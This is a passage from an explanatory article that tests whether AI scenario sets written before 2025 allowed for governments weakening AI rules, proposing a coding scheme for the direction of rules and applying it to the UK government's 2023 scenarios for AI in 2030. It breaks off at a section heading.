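# Did AI Scenarios Written Before 2025 Allow for Rules Being Weakened?

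## What scenario sets are and what their authors saw between 2018 and 2024

A scenario set is a group of alternative futures that an author publishes together so that planners can test their plans against each one. Nobody expects any of them to come true as written, and authors often leave out probabilities. A policy that holds up tolerably in four futures out of five is much safer than one that works in only one.

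Between about 2018 and 2024, governments, research institutes and individual authors wrote scenario sets about artificial intelligence (AI). The claim examined here is that these sets showed AI rules tightening or staying the same, and seldom showed a government undoing rules it had adopted. The claim became worth checking in 2025, when the United States changed course on AI policy.

### How authors build a set

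Authors turn to scenarios when forecasts are weak, as they have been for AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues this from two forecasting exercises. In 2019 the prediction site Metaculus held a tournament on AI progress, and its forecasters only narrowly beat chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later had practised forecasters and subject experts debate existential risks for months, and the two groups still did not converge on AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, a US policy research institute (language models did most of the drafting, under human direction). They draw a comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a contingency because it is plausible and would matter, without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues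 also warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains the usual method of writing scenarios in terms beginners can follow. Participants first collect the trends that could shape a policy area, under headings such as political, economic, technological and legislative. They keep those that are both important and highly uncertain, ideally ten or more. They then turn uncertain factors into axes, each running between two extreme outcomes that need not be good or bad. They cross two axes that do not depend on each other to make a grid of four boxes, each with a different combination of extremes. For each box, they describe what life is like, choose a name that does not reveal their preferences, and write a story. A group of eight to twelve people can do the workshop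 part in four or five hours, so that month's news probably influences the result.

With two extremes per axis, *n* axes give 2ⁿ combinations, so five axes give 32. The British team that wrote a set on AI in 2023 had five axes. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that the team tested each outcome against every other, threw out the combinations that made no sense together, and had 13 left. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Convergence Analysis describes two cases with more combinations. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would work under different AI futures, had 486 possible combinations, so they gave up on combining the variables and examined each one by itself. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and just over 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computational method to find four clusters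 in the answers.

Each of these cuts removes some futures, and a future in which rules are loosened can be removed at any stage. Authors may never list regulation as an uncertainty, or they may fold it into a broader axis such as "safety". They may also discard the combination in which AI grows dangerous and governments relax the rules, because it looks incoherent. Even an axis that runs from strict rules to lax ones shows only where the rules end up, so it doesn't distinguish a government that never regulated from one that regulated and then repealed its rules.

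### End state, storyline and policy-off

Suppose a health ministry wants to plan for AI diagnosis up to 2035. Its planners choose two axes, the accuracy of the tools and the trust of patients, and one of the four resulting boxes combines accurate tools with distrustful patients. The *end state* is the situation at the final date, which in this box is that hospitals own excellent software that most patients refuse. The *storyline* is the sequence of events that leads there. In 2029 a hospital chain hides a run of missed tumours, in 2031 a newspaper finds out, and by 2033 insurers have stopped paying for AI diagnosis. The set is *policy-off* if the planners write it without any new action by their own ministry, though insurers, newspapers and foreign governments may still act. The ministry can then add a draft licensing scheme to each of the four futures and see what the scheme would change.

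If the ministry began requiring a doctor to countersign every AI diagnosis in 2026, and the requirement is still there in the 2035 end state, a reader cannot tell whether the ministry kept the rule throughout or suspended it in 2030 and restored it after the scandal. That suspension would be a *rollback*, meaning the repeal, suspension or weakening of a rule or commitment that a government or institution has already adopted. An end state without the requirement would imply a rollback at some point. In a policy-off set, the planners have excluded the suspension in advance, because suspending a rule is also a new action.

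GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the British set from 2023, is policy-off for a sensible reason. It leaves out new interventions by the UK government so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. It concedes that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" until 2030, but the 2026 update keeps the same convention. The convention excludes new action only by the home government, so a British scenario could still have shown the US or the EU scrapping its own rules.

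Climate modellers have an older version of this device, the "no-policy baseline", which is a future without explicit action on emissions. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) reports that studies of emissions cuts have often used such a baseline as their point of comparison, and that the practice has come under growing scrutiny. A no-policy baseline leaves out climate policy, whereas the British policy-off rule keeps existing law and forbids additions. But they share a weakness. Assuming "no new action" is close to neutral for a government with almost no AI rules, but for a government with many, it amounts to a forecast that none will be repealed.

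Whether a scenario set should treat regulation as an uncertainty depends on who will use the set. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to influence what another must take as given. Policymakers in Brussels can change European AI law, but people in London or Nairobi have no control over it, so an author there has good reason to write scenarios in which the law is weakened as well as ones in which it holds.

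### The policy record from 2019 to 2024

The first international step came on 22 May 2019 with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, which describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy, none of them legally binding. A month later, leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD later revised the text twice without weakening it. On 8 November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

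The European Union went further and wrote a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Radel-Cormann (2024) in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban some uses, set strict testing and data requirements for "high-risk" systems, impose transparency duties on a third group, and require little or nothing of the rest. European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, lists the dates that followed. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators struck a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions according to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's summary of the law's passage. The Council followed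 on 21 May. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, records that the law was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July.

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which put the "highest urgency" on governing AI safely. In November the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments issued a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

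Biden's order, the summit, the OECD's new definition and the EU deal all fell within six weeks. The British team was working at this time, and worked fast because its scenarios had to feed into the summit. Half a year later, in May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024) reported it as the first binding international treaty on the subject. The EU gave final approval to its AI Act within days of the convention's adoption.

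### Why the line seemed to rise

Anyone who plotted these events would have drawn a line going up. Each of them added an instrument or a duty, and the instruments were getting harder: a recommendation in 2019, then a statute and a treaty in 2024. The line even had a printed continuation. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages, and KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational safety commission, lists them. The bans would apply from 2 February 2025 and the bulk of the law from 2 August 2026. An author writing in the summer of 2024 could extend the trend by two years simply by copying out Article 113. (EU legislators have since postponed the rules for one large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows.)

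Officials also expected other countries to imitate the EU. *AI Act* (2024), the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, presented the law as the first of its kind and one that "can set a global standard". If other countries copied the law, stringency (how much the rules in force require of AI developers and users) would rise there too.

All of this is decent evidence that governments wanted more rules in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show much about whether the rules would last. For most of the period there was little AI-specific law to repeal, and almost none of the many new rules had been tested. The EU statute was weeks old in the summer of 2024, and its first bans were still half a year away.

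### Signs that pointed the other way

The clearest counter-evidence came before the OECD acted. On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The phrase "reduce barriers" appears three times, in the guiding principles, the objectives and the instructions on regulation. Trump gave the White House budget office 180 days to write a memorandum for all agencies on how to approach AI. The office had to consider ways to lower barriers to the use of AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and submit plans consistent with the memorandum.

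The two presidents' aims overlapped. Trump's order also called for public trust and for the protection of privacy and civil liberties, and the United States joined the OECD recommendation under Trump. Biden's order included a principle on innovation and competition. But the two presidents saw different dangers. In 2019 Trump was mainly concerned that rules would slow American companies down. Biden asked for "rigorous regulation" in the passage on civil rights, and treated enforceable standards as necessary for Americans to trust AI.

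So American policy had already changed emphasis once with a change of president. Both presidents had also used executive orders, which a successor can revoke without Congress. Two presidential elections would take place between late 2023 and 2030, so a scenario written then about 2030 could plausibly include a reversal of federal policy. Trump did revoke Biden's order in January 2025.

The drafting of the EU's AI Act was a milder hint that rules could be weakened, because lawmakers loosened some provisions and tightened others. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Council's 2022 text narrowed the definition of an AI system, kept systems unlikely to cause serious harm out of the high-risk category, and excluded defence and national security, but it also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. Parliament largely exempted research and open-source components and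 added rules for general-purpose models. The final law prohibits more than the Commission had proposed. None of this was a rollback, since no rule was yet in force, but it showed that there was organised pressure in both directions and that those who wanted looser rules won some of the arguments.

People who run scenario workshops were also familiar with the idea of loosening rules. GO-Science's manual uses "cutting red tape" as its example of a change that some participants will welcome as efficient and others will fear as a loss of safeguards.

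### Three parts of the claim

The claim combines three statements that need different evidence. The first is that rules tighten. To support it, a storyline has to show rules becoming stricter through some law, treaty or duty that did not exist at the start.

The second statement is that rules stay the same. A scenario supports this if its author says that existing rules stay in place. A scenario that never mentions rules is easily mistaken for support, but it is compatible with anything, including repeal. Together, the first two statements describe a *monotonic* path, on which stringency never falls.

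The third, that governments seldom undo rules, is about frequency, so one published scenario with a repeal would not refute it, though it would refute a claim that they never do. A count of repeals should include only scenarios that could have shown one. A policy-off set could not have shown its home government repealing anything, so the absence of a repeal there is little evidence of what its authors thought possible. Its treatment of other governments is better evidence, because the authors were free to choose what those governments did.

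## How to classify the direction of rules in a scenario

To test the claim, readers have to decide which way the rules move in each scenario. Careful readers can disagree about that, so they should settle the procedure before they start. The procedure has five steps: deciding which scenarios count, naming the government whose rules are at issue, listing the rules it has at the start, recording every later change, and classifying the direction of the rules.

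Researchers who code real policies have already worked out most of how to classify the direction of a rule change. *Conceptualizing and measuring migration policy change* (de Haas, Natter and Vezzoli, 2015) describes a database of 6,505 policy changes in 45 countries. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes the Oxford tracker, which scored the pandemic rules of 185 countries daily for three years. The closest published method is in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), which compares pairs of Chinese government directives and classifies whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one, or concerns something else. Scenarios are harder to code than real laws, which have dates and full texts, because a scenario author may cover ten years of regulation in half a sentence.

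### Which scenarios count

A set of scenarios counts if it contains at least two alternative futures published together, covers AI or its governance, ends on a date that was still in the future at the time of writing, and was finished between 1 January 2018 and 31 December 2024. The closing date matters most because, after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, an author could include a repeal simply by following the news. *The value of mass produced Covid 19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) similarly limited its assessment of the quality of pandemic scenarios to those from the first six months of the 2020 pandemic.

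The date rule excludes some obvious candidates, such as *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025), which offers four AI futures. GO-Science's British scenarios were published in 2025 but stay in because the team wrote them in 2023. Their 2026 update is excluded. Single forecasts and policy games belong on a separate list. A rollback of rules in one of them still shows that somebody considered the possibility, but the absence of a rollback means less when the author described only one future.

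Coders also have to ignore what they know about later events. When de Haas and colleagues graded the size of policy changes, they gave Germany's 1961 recruitment agreement with Turkey a middling score because its text covered only low-skilled workers from one country, although they knew how much migration had followed. Coders should not use the US government's actions in 2025 to classify a 2023 remark about "political pressure on regulators" as a rollback.

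### One government and its list of rules

A sentence such as "regulation loosens" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whose regulation it is. Chang and colleagues encountered this problem when they audited their own labels. Of 158 pairs of directives whose jurisdictions differed or were unclear, they relabelled 60 as unrelated, because one prefecture cannot revise another's policy. Similarly, a scenario that contrasts a lax country with a strict one does not show that either government weakened its rules.

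The coder fills in a separate row for each government. In a policy-off set, where the home government takes no new action, the coder marks the home government's row as closed and codes the other governments normally.

The coder then lists the government's rules at the start of the scenario. If the author does not name them, the coder can take them from the public record on the day the author finished writing, and should say so.

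Later changes need to be split into separate measures, because a single law can tighten some rules and loosen others. De Haas and colleagues give the example of Italy's Law 94 of 2009, which raised the maximum detention of irregular migrants from 60 to 180 days but also gave foreign graduates of Italian universities 12 months to look for work. They coded the detention measure +1 (more restrictive than before) and the graduate measure −1 (less restrictive). They used 0 where no comparison was possible, for instance when a country introduced a completely new selection system. An AI law that replaced licensing with liability for damage might be coded 0 for the same reason.

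Counting rule changes by direction can overturn a general impression. Since 1945, 47 per cent of changes to migration policy have loosened the rules and 31 per cent have tightened them, although people in public and academic debate often assume that policy has grown stricter.

### Stringency as a function of time

Let rᵢ(t) be the score of rule *i* at date *t*. It is 1 from the day the government adopts the rule, and 0 before adoption and after a repeal or during a suspension. The government's stringency is the sum over its *n* rules:

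s(t) = r₁(t) + r₂(t) + … + rₙ(t)

A path is monotonic if s(t₁) ≤ s(t₂) whenever t₁ is earlier than t₂. A rollback is any fall in a rule's value after adoption, so that rᵢ(t₂) < rᵢ(t₁) for at least one rule. Whenever s falls, at least one rule must have fallen, but a rule can also fall without changing s, as when a government repeals one rule and adopts another on the same day. The coder therefore checks each rule before looking at the sum, s.

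Scoring rules as 0 or 1 is crude. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025), a review of ways to measure regulation, describes an approach that separates density, the number of rules and instruments, from intensity, which is how strict they are and how widely they apply. The sum s(t) mostly captures density. If a government keeps its licensing law but raises the size threshold until half the developers are exempt, it has weakened the law without changing the number of rules. The coder can lower that rule's score to ½, which is arbitrary but records the weakening. Few scenarios include enough detail for a finer score.

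Both definitions compare s at two dates, but an end state gives it at only one. If s(2030) = 3, s could have risen from 0, fallen from 5, or dropped from 3 to 1 and returned to 3. A higher starting value in the public record, such as s(2023) = 4, proves a rollback, but a lower one doesn't rule it out because s could have dipped in between. The coder marks these cases "end state only" so that nobody later counts them as monotonic.

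Monotonicity is also a demanding standard, since a single fall breaks it. Chang and colleagues used a trained language model to label pairs of Chinese directives on AI. They counted 1,147 broadenings, 86 narrowings and 18 outright reversals since 2013, and concluded that China's AI policy was not the monotonic tightening that Western media often describe. Their "broadening" includes extra money and wider reach as well as stricter duties, so the figures don't directly measure stringency. Still, they show that a policy area can grow for a decade even as many directives narrow or reverse earlier ones.

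### The six classes

| Class | Condition | What the author has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | s is higher at a later date and no rule's score falls | A new law, treaty or duty |
| Level | s stays the same, above zero, and no rule's score falls | That existing rules remain |
| Weak from the start | s is at or near zero at every date | That the government never regulated much |
| Silent | The text does not show how s moves | Nothing about what happens to the rules |
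| Rollback | At least one rule's score falls after adoption | A repeal, suspension or weakening |
| Change of purpose | An institution survives but its aim changes; s may take any path | The old aim and the new one |

A scenario in which a government tightens its rules for six years and repeals one in the seventh counts as a rollback, even if the rules end up stricter than they began.

A scenario that is "weak from the start" can end with the same rules as a rollback, and its rules stay unchanged, as in a level scenario. But its government had nothing to undo, so the scenario shows neither a rollback nor rules that last. Coders need to define "weak" in advance, and the simplest choice is to use it for scenarios with no binding rule specific to AI.

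Change of purpose can accompany any of the other classes, so the coder records it in addition to the scenario's main class.

### An invented country

Veldonia, an invented federation, has two national AI rules in 2026. One of its provinces, home to 30 per cent of the population, has none of its own. Over the next four years, the national government cuts back its rules and the province introduces some.

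| Rule | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National: register large models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| National: report serious incidents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Provincial: test models before release | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Provincial: label AI-made images | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Provincial: audit hiring software | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| National s(t) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Provincial s(t) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of both | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The sum goes from 2 to 3 and stays there. A coder who looked only at the sum would classify Veldonia as monotonic and rising, although its national government has abolished all its AI rules. Coding each row separately gives the correct result, a national rollback and a provincial rise.

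The sum is not a reliable guide even to Veldonia as a whole, because its direction depends on how the coder weights the rules. If the coder weights each provincial rule by the share of people it covers, the totals become 2, then 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, then 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so Veldonia appears to be loosening its rules instead of tightening them.

Published indices carry the same risk. Hale and colleagues warn that composite measures can leave out important information. Their general national series records the strictest policy anywhere in a country, with a lower weight if it covers only some regions, so a national repeal would barely change the series if one state kept an equally strict rule. To address this, they publish a separate series for eight countries that covers the national government's own policies, which is the relevant one for the present claim. Averages across countries can also hide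 a repeal. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) reports that the OECD's index of environmental policy stringency, averaged over European countries, follows a nearly straight line. The line could look much the same if one government had cut its rules while the rest kept adding to theirs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a parliament adopts a testing duty in 2026, to apply from 2028, and then postpones the start to 2030. The law has not been repealed, but from 2028 to 2030 developers face less than the adopted text would have required. The coder scores the rule 1 from 2026, 0 from 2028 and 1 again from 2030, which makes the delay a temporary rollback. By this convention, the EU's postponement of some high-risk rules to December 2027 is also a rollback, though a much milder one than a repeal.

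If the parliament instead repeals the duty in 2027, before anyone has had to comply, the score drops from 1 to 0 and the case is again a rollback. This result depends on counting from adoption. Hale and colleagues counted a policy from when it took effect in practice, which makes sense for finding out what rules people lived under on a given day, but by that method the testing duty would have scored 0 throughout and left no trace in the record. *Capital Flows and the Stabilizing Role of Macroprudential Policies in CESEE* (2020) uses a compromise for bank rules in central, eastern and southeastern Europe. It dates a tightening from its announcement, because banks begin preparing at once, and a loosening from its implementation, because banks must follow the old rule until then. AI developers probably prepare for adopted laws as well. A bill that fails in parliament is not a rollback, because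 the government never adopted it.

Weak enforcement is harder to classify, because the law may stay unchanged while inspectors stop visiting. The migration database and the Oxford tracker both record official rules but not enforcement. Radaelli and Rangoni describe "formal intensity", a later refinement by Bauer and Knill that covers the staff, money and procedures behind a rule. Bauer and Knill added it because a government can dismantle a policy by weakening the agency that runs it. For scenarios, the coder can check whether the government decided to stop enforcement. If the storyline has the government order an end to enforcement or close the responsible office, the coder treats the rule as suspended and scores it 0. If inspectors merely do a poor job, the coder notes this but doesn't change the score.

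If a company promises to let outside experts test its models and later drops the promise, s(t) does not change, because no law required the testing. Including pledges in s(t) would make a company's decision look like a change in the law. Hale and colleagues likewise left voluntary business closures out of their scores. The coder still records the dropped promise as the rollback of a commitment, in a separate column under the company's name. If a government abandons its own non-binding declaration, the coder records that in the same column under the government's name.

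When a scenario renames a safety body, the coder compares the body's tasks and powers before and after. Under Chang and colleagues' codebook, a change of name alone is not a policy shift. If Veldonia's Office for AI Safety becomes the Office for AI Growth but still tests the same models with the same powers, the coder classifies its rules as level. If the office now spends its time helping companies find customers abroad, the coder also records a change of purpose. If it has also lost the power to demand access to models, the coder records a rollback as well.

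New wording can also hide a real reversal. China introduced its Zero-COVID policy in 2020 as epidemic control, then described lifting it in late 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability. A coder who sorted the documents by topic would treat them as unrelated. Chang and colleagues therefore had their annotators decide first whether both texts governed the same programme, and then which direction the policy had moved. Coders should ask the same questions in the same order when a scenario renames a safety body.

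### Why silence is not stagnation

An author can discuss regulation without saying how it will change, as Costa and Aparicio do. They included "regulation" among their literature search terms, and they recommend "robust regulatory frameworks" for finance. But they describe their four scenarios (Optimistic Future, Technological Stagnation, Sustainability Focus and Economic Downturn) through education, energy and finance, and never state whether AI rules tighten, stay the same or loosen, so all four count as silent. The stagnation in Technological Stagnation refers to the technology, not the rules.

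Labeling a scenario "level" when it doesn't say which way rules move would attribute to its authors a forecast they never made. Designers of policy datasets keep a separate code for such gaps. In the Oxford tracker, a blank means the team has no data, and a 0 means the government has no such policy. *Learning to Regulate* (2025), a dataset of controls on moving money across borders, uses "neutral" for administrative or unclear changes and "undefined" for measures whose direction the source does not specify.

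How the coder counts silent scenarios can change the result substantially. In an invented set of 12 scenarios, rules tighten in three, stay level in one and are rolled back in two, while six are silent. If the coder counts silence as level, 10 of the 12, or 83 per cent, fit the claim that rules tighten or stay the same. If the coder leaves out the silent scenarios, four of six fit, or 67 per cent. The true figure lies between four and ten out of 12, so anyone who reports a single percentage should also report how many scenarios were silent.

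### How two coders check each other

Two people code the same scenarios separately, using the same written instructions, and compare results. De Haas and colleagues used a method that takes less work. One person coded, two colleagues reviewed the coding, and a protocol recorded how they settled the difficult cases. But reviewers who have seen the first answer may be inclined to accept it.

Suppose Ana and Ben code 20 scenarios. The rows below are Ana's classes and the columns are Ben's.

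| | Silent | Level | Rising | Rollback | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Level | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's total | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The coders agree on the 7 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 15 scenarios on the diagonal, or 75 per cent. If each had assigned the same totals at random, their expected agreement by chance would be (10×8 + 4×7 + 5×4 + 1×1) / 400, or about 32 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. Here it is (0.75 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

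Four of their five disagreements are between silent and level, so Ana and Ben should first rewrite the rule for telling those two apart. The instructions can affect the labels more than the choice of coder does. When two experts relabelled a sample for Chang and colleagues, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time on whether two directives were related at all, but each matched the original labels only about 44 per cent of the time. The original annotators had used a looser definition of "related".

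The same two experts agreed on the full five-way label for 75.6 per cent of 119 pairs (kappa 0.527). They agreed most on outright reversals, where the later text usually contains an explicit word for repeal. They often disagreed about degree. Both experts labelled 20 pairs as continuing, broadening or narrowing, but they chose the same one of those three labels for only seven. A count of outright repeals in scenarios should therefore be fairly dependable, and a count of mild weakenings much less so.

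Agreement scores are also hard to interpret when a class is rare. Say Ana and Ben each find exactly one rollback among the 20 scenarios, but not in the same one. They agree on the other 18, which is 90 per cent. Chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. They have not agreed on a single rollback despite the 90 per cent agreement, and one changed answer could move kappa a long way. With numbers this small, it's better for them to list every scenario that either of them called a rollback, copy out the sentence that persuaded them, and argue about each one.

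## A worked example: the UK government's 2023 scenarios for AI in 2030

The UK scenarios are a good first test of the coding procedure because GO-Science published its method with them, so a coder can see which factors the team considered and which it dropped.

The set qualifies on date, although the full report came out late. DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the web page where the UK's science and technology department keeps its papers for the first AI Safety Summit, shows that the department added the scenarios on 28 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. But GO-Science had dated the report January 2024, and nobody seems to have revised the text afterwards, since it still treats the EU's AI Act as a proposal and Sweden as a country about to join NATO. Shorter versions of all five scenarios had appeared on 25 October 2023 in GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023),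 which promised a fuller report "shortly". So the scenarios can't have drawn on the news of 2025, and a coder has two versions to compare.

### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

Across the two papers, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The outsiders it thanks by name are mostly academics and people from AI companies, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Nobody on that list has a post in American politics or government, although the British Foreign Office contributed to the project.

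The team started with 27 uncertain factors (the printed table has 29) and grouped them under five axes: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. The capability axis, for example, runs from gradual improvement in generative AI to a self-improving system that sets its own goals. The five axes gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and the experts chose five of those. GO-Science concedes that the two-ended axes are "unrealistically binary" and used them only to narrow the options. The team then scored each of the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every axis and wrote several pages about each.

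In the workshops, the experts also judged which outcomes fitted together. They linked rapid progress in AI with less safety because "safety and regulations tend to lag behind capability". They expected more international cooperation to make coherent global rules more likely, and AI therefore safer. In this picture, rules may develop too slowly or be badly coordinated, but they aren't weakened. The experts did think that very capable AI might set off an arms race between countries, but they don't seem to have asked whether a government in an arms race might scrap rules it already had.

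The authors also removed every scenario that was largely favourable, because most of the experts believed that a good outcome would need new policy. This particularly affects the cooperation axis, where no scenario scores above 3. The set therefore contains no future in which countries cooperate closely on AI.

### Where regulation fits in

Domestic regulation is not on the list of uncertain factors. Under ownership and access, the team listed factors such as market structure, investment and the supply of computing power. Under use, it listed public sentiment, skills and misuse. Geopolitics has four entries: international cooperation on AI, cooperation on other global issues, the level of conflict, and supply chains. None of the entries covers whether British, American or European AI law will be stricter or looser in 2030. Regulation is also missing from the four trends GO-Science considered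 fairly certain, so GO-Science didn't assume a direction for it there either.

In October 2023, however, GO-Science did include "the impact of any future regulations" among the uncertainties about who would build and control AI. It also said that agreement on the need for regulation would affect countries' ability to manage risks together. The longer report has no separate entry for either item. GO-Science may have thought that "international cooperation on AI" covered both, but a country can change its own rules without cooperating with anyone.

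The gap became a practical problem when the team sought the public's views on the scenarios. A research company called Thinks recruited 32 people in three places and held two workshops with each group. The organisers asked participants to weigh up safety, capability, use and "constraints". They added regulations and laws to "constraints" because, as GO-Science acknowledges, participants would otherwise have had no opportunity to discuss them in that exercise.

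When discussing AI Disappoints, the scenario in which the technology improves only slowly, some participants felt that constraints and safety could be "relaxed somewhat" to get more benefit from AI, as long as this didn't come at the expense of safety overall. "Constraints" also covered access to data and powerful computers, so they may not all have been thinking of laws. Still, this is the most direct suggestion of looser rules in the report, and it came from members of the public who had spent a few hours on the subject.

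Of the five axes, only the one for global cooperation mentions regulation. At its high end, countries share resources and "align regulations", and at its low end, they withhold resources and "take regulations in different directions". Neither end specifies how strict the rules are. The US, the EU and Britain could align their regulations by all repealing their AI rules. The US and the EU could take theirs in different directions if the US repealed rules while the EU added more, or if both tightened their rules in incompatible ways.

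The scores don't show whether rules become stricter or weaker either. The five scenarios score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for cooperation in 2030, but GO-Science gives no score for 2023 to compare them with. Even a 2023 score wouldn't settle this, because the scores measure how well governments work together, not what they require of AI developers.

### Fifteen turning points and no legislation

A coder has to use the storylines to find a direction. Each scenario has a list of the "key turning points in 2025" that led to it, with 15 across all the scenarios.

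| Scenario | Turning points in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and only big labs can afford what is left. Open-source researchers turn to systems that need less computing power. Hostile groups follow this work closely. |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centres run short of capacity and prices jump. Sellers find that specialised AI products earn more. Inflation lasts and labour stays expensive, so firms automate. |
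| AI 'Wild West' | Tools for phishing and identity theft appear on the dark web. New online platforms launch before their owners know how to moderate them. AI products from authoritarian states go on sale worldwide. |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new design calms fears that progress is slowing. Companies that use AI to assist their workers outperform those that lay them off. Labs race each other. AI leads to a major medical advance, and public opinion warms. |
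| AI Disappoints | Delayed products set off an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis. The media mock AI companies for promising too much. |

No government adopts, weakens or withdraws an AI rule in any of these 15 events. Governments are presumably involved in the conflict that disrupts chip supplies, and authoritarian states are somehow connected to the products that go on sale, but most of the people who act are researchers, managers, criminals and journalists. The event closest to regulation is the slow start to moderation on the new platforms, where the platforms' own operators write the rules.

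GO-Science included persistent inflation and a shortage of data centres in its scenarios, so it didn't limit itself to technology. 2025 was an obvious year for political change because the US would hold a presidential election in November 2024, but no election appears among the turning points. The evidence chapter discusses elections as targets for AI-made disinformation, but not as events that might change AI policy.

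Each scenario lists only two to four events, which are meant to explain why AI turned out powerful, widespread or disappointing. The authors may have thought a change in the law mattered less than a chip shortage. The rest of the text is better evidence of whether they considered a rollback.

### Near misses

The evidence chapter contains a real rollback, though it concerns the climate. In a passage on whether cooperation on one issue encourages cooperation on another, GO-Science notes that the US left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The news story it cites has the words "Biden's first act" in its headline, so GO-Science had a recent example of the US abandoning an international commitment and a new president restoring it within months. It went on to ask whether world leaders would regroup on climate change and what that might mean for cooperation on AI, but not whether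 a future president might abandon an AI commitment as an earlier president had abandoned the Paris Agreement.

AI Disappoints also makes a link with climate policy, but a hopeful one. As the effects of climate change get worse, governments become more willing to work together.

The five storylines come closest to describing deregulation in half a sentence of AI Disrupts the Workforce. In this scenario, automation has affected heavily regulated industries such as construction less than others. But "as regulations change in other countries", people in those industries call for Britain to do the same. The other countries have probably loosened their rules, because the passage treats strict regulation as the reason these industries have automated less. However, GO-Science doesn't name any country or rule, or say whether the rules were loosened or tightened. They could be ordinary building-site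 regulations that don't mention AI. The shorter October version omits the sentence.

In its advice to officials after the AI Disappoints story, GO-Science suggests that slow progress could make it easier for governments to agree on how to regulate AI, but could also lead them to "deprioritise the issue". In October it had asked whether the shift of attention would mean "losing momentum on existing AI safety issues". A government that loses interest will probably write fewer new rules and may enforce the old ones badly. Under the coding procedure, neither is a rollback unless the government decides to stop enforcement. The warning is also not part of the story, in which several cases of misuse lead the public to demand better regulation.

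GO-Science gave its clearest picture of governments turning away from safety in Global Dissonance. This is one of ten "wildcards", shocks that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030 and described separately from the five scenarios. In it, states compete fiercely over supply chains and chips, introduce export controls, and set aside safety and sustainability to concentrate on making AI more capable. No government repeals a law, and the export controls are new restrictions. But the wildcard resembles a change of purpose, because states stop treating safety as an aim and pursue economic strength instead.

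GO-Science's advice on preparing for surprises shows the same tendency. It tells planners to consider policies that fail, trends that stop, and events that nobody expected. Its example of an unexpected event is everyone in the world coming to support the same industry safety standards. A reversal of American policy would have fit well among the trends that stop, but the example given there is the big technology companies losing their lead.

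Two other phrases can mislead a coder who searches the text for keywords. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge warns that it may become harder to "roll back" new releases, meaning releases of AI models. It also asks whether fears about AI will cause a "U-turn" in how much people use it. In the October version of the same scenario, GO-Science described a new "dash for AI" in 2030 as countries and companies positioned themselves, which might well have put pressure on safety rules. The longer version replaced this with slow progress towards agreement.

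### Did "policy-off" rule out a reversal in Washington?

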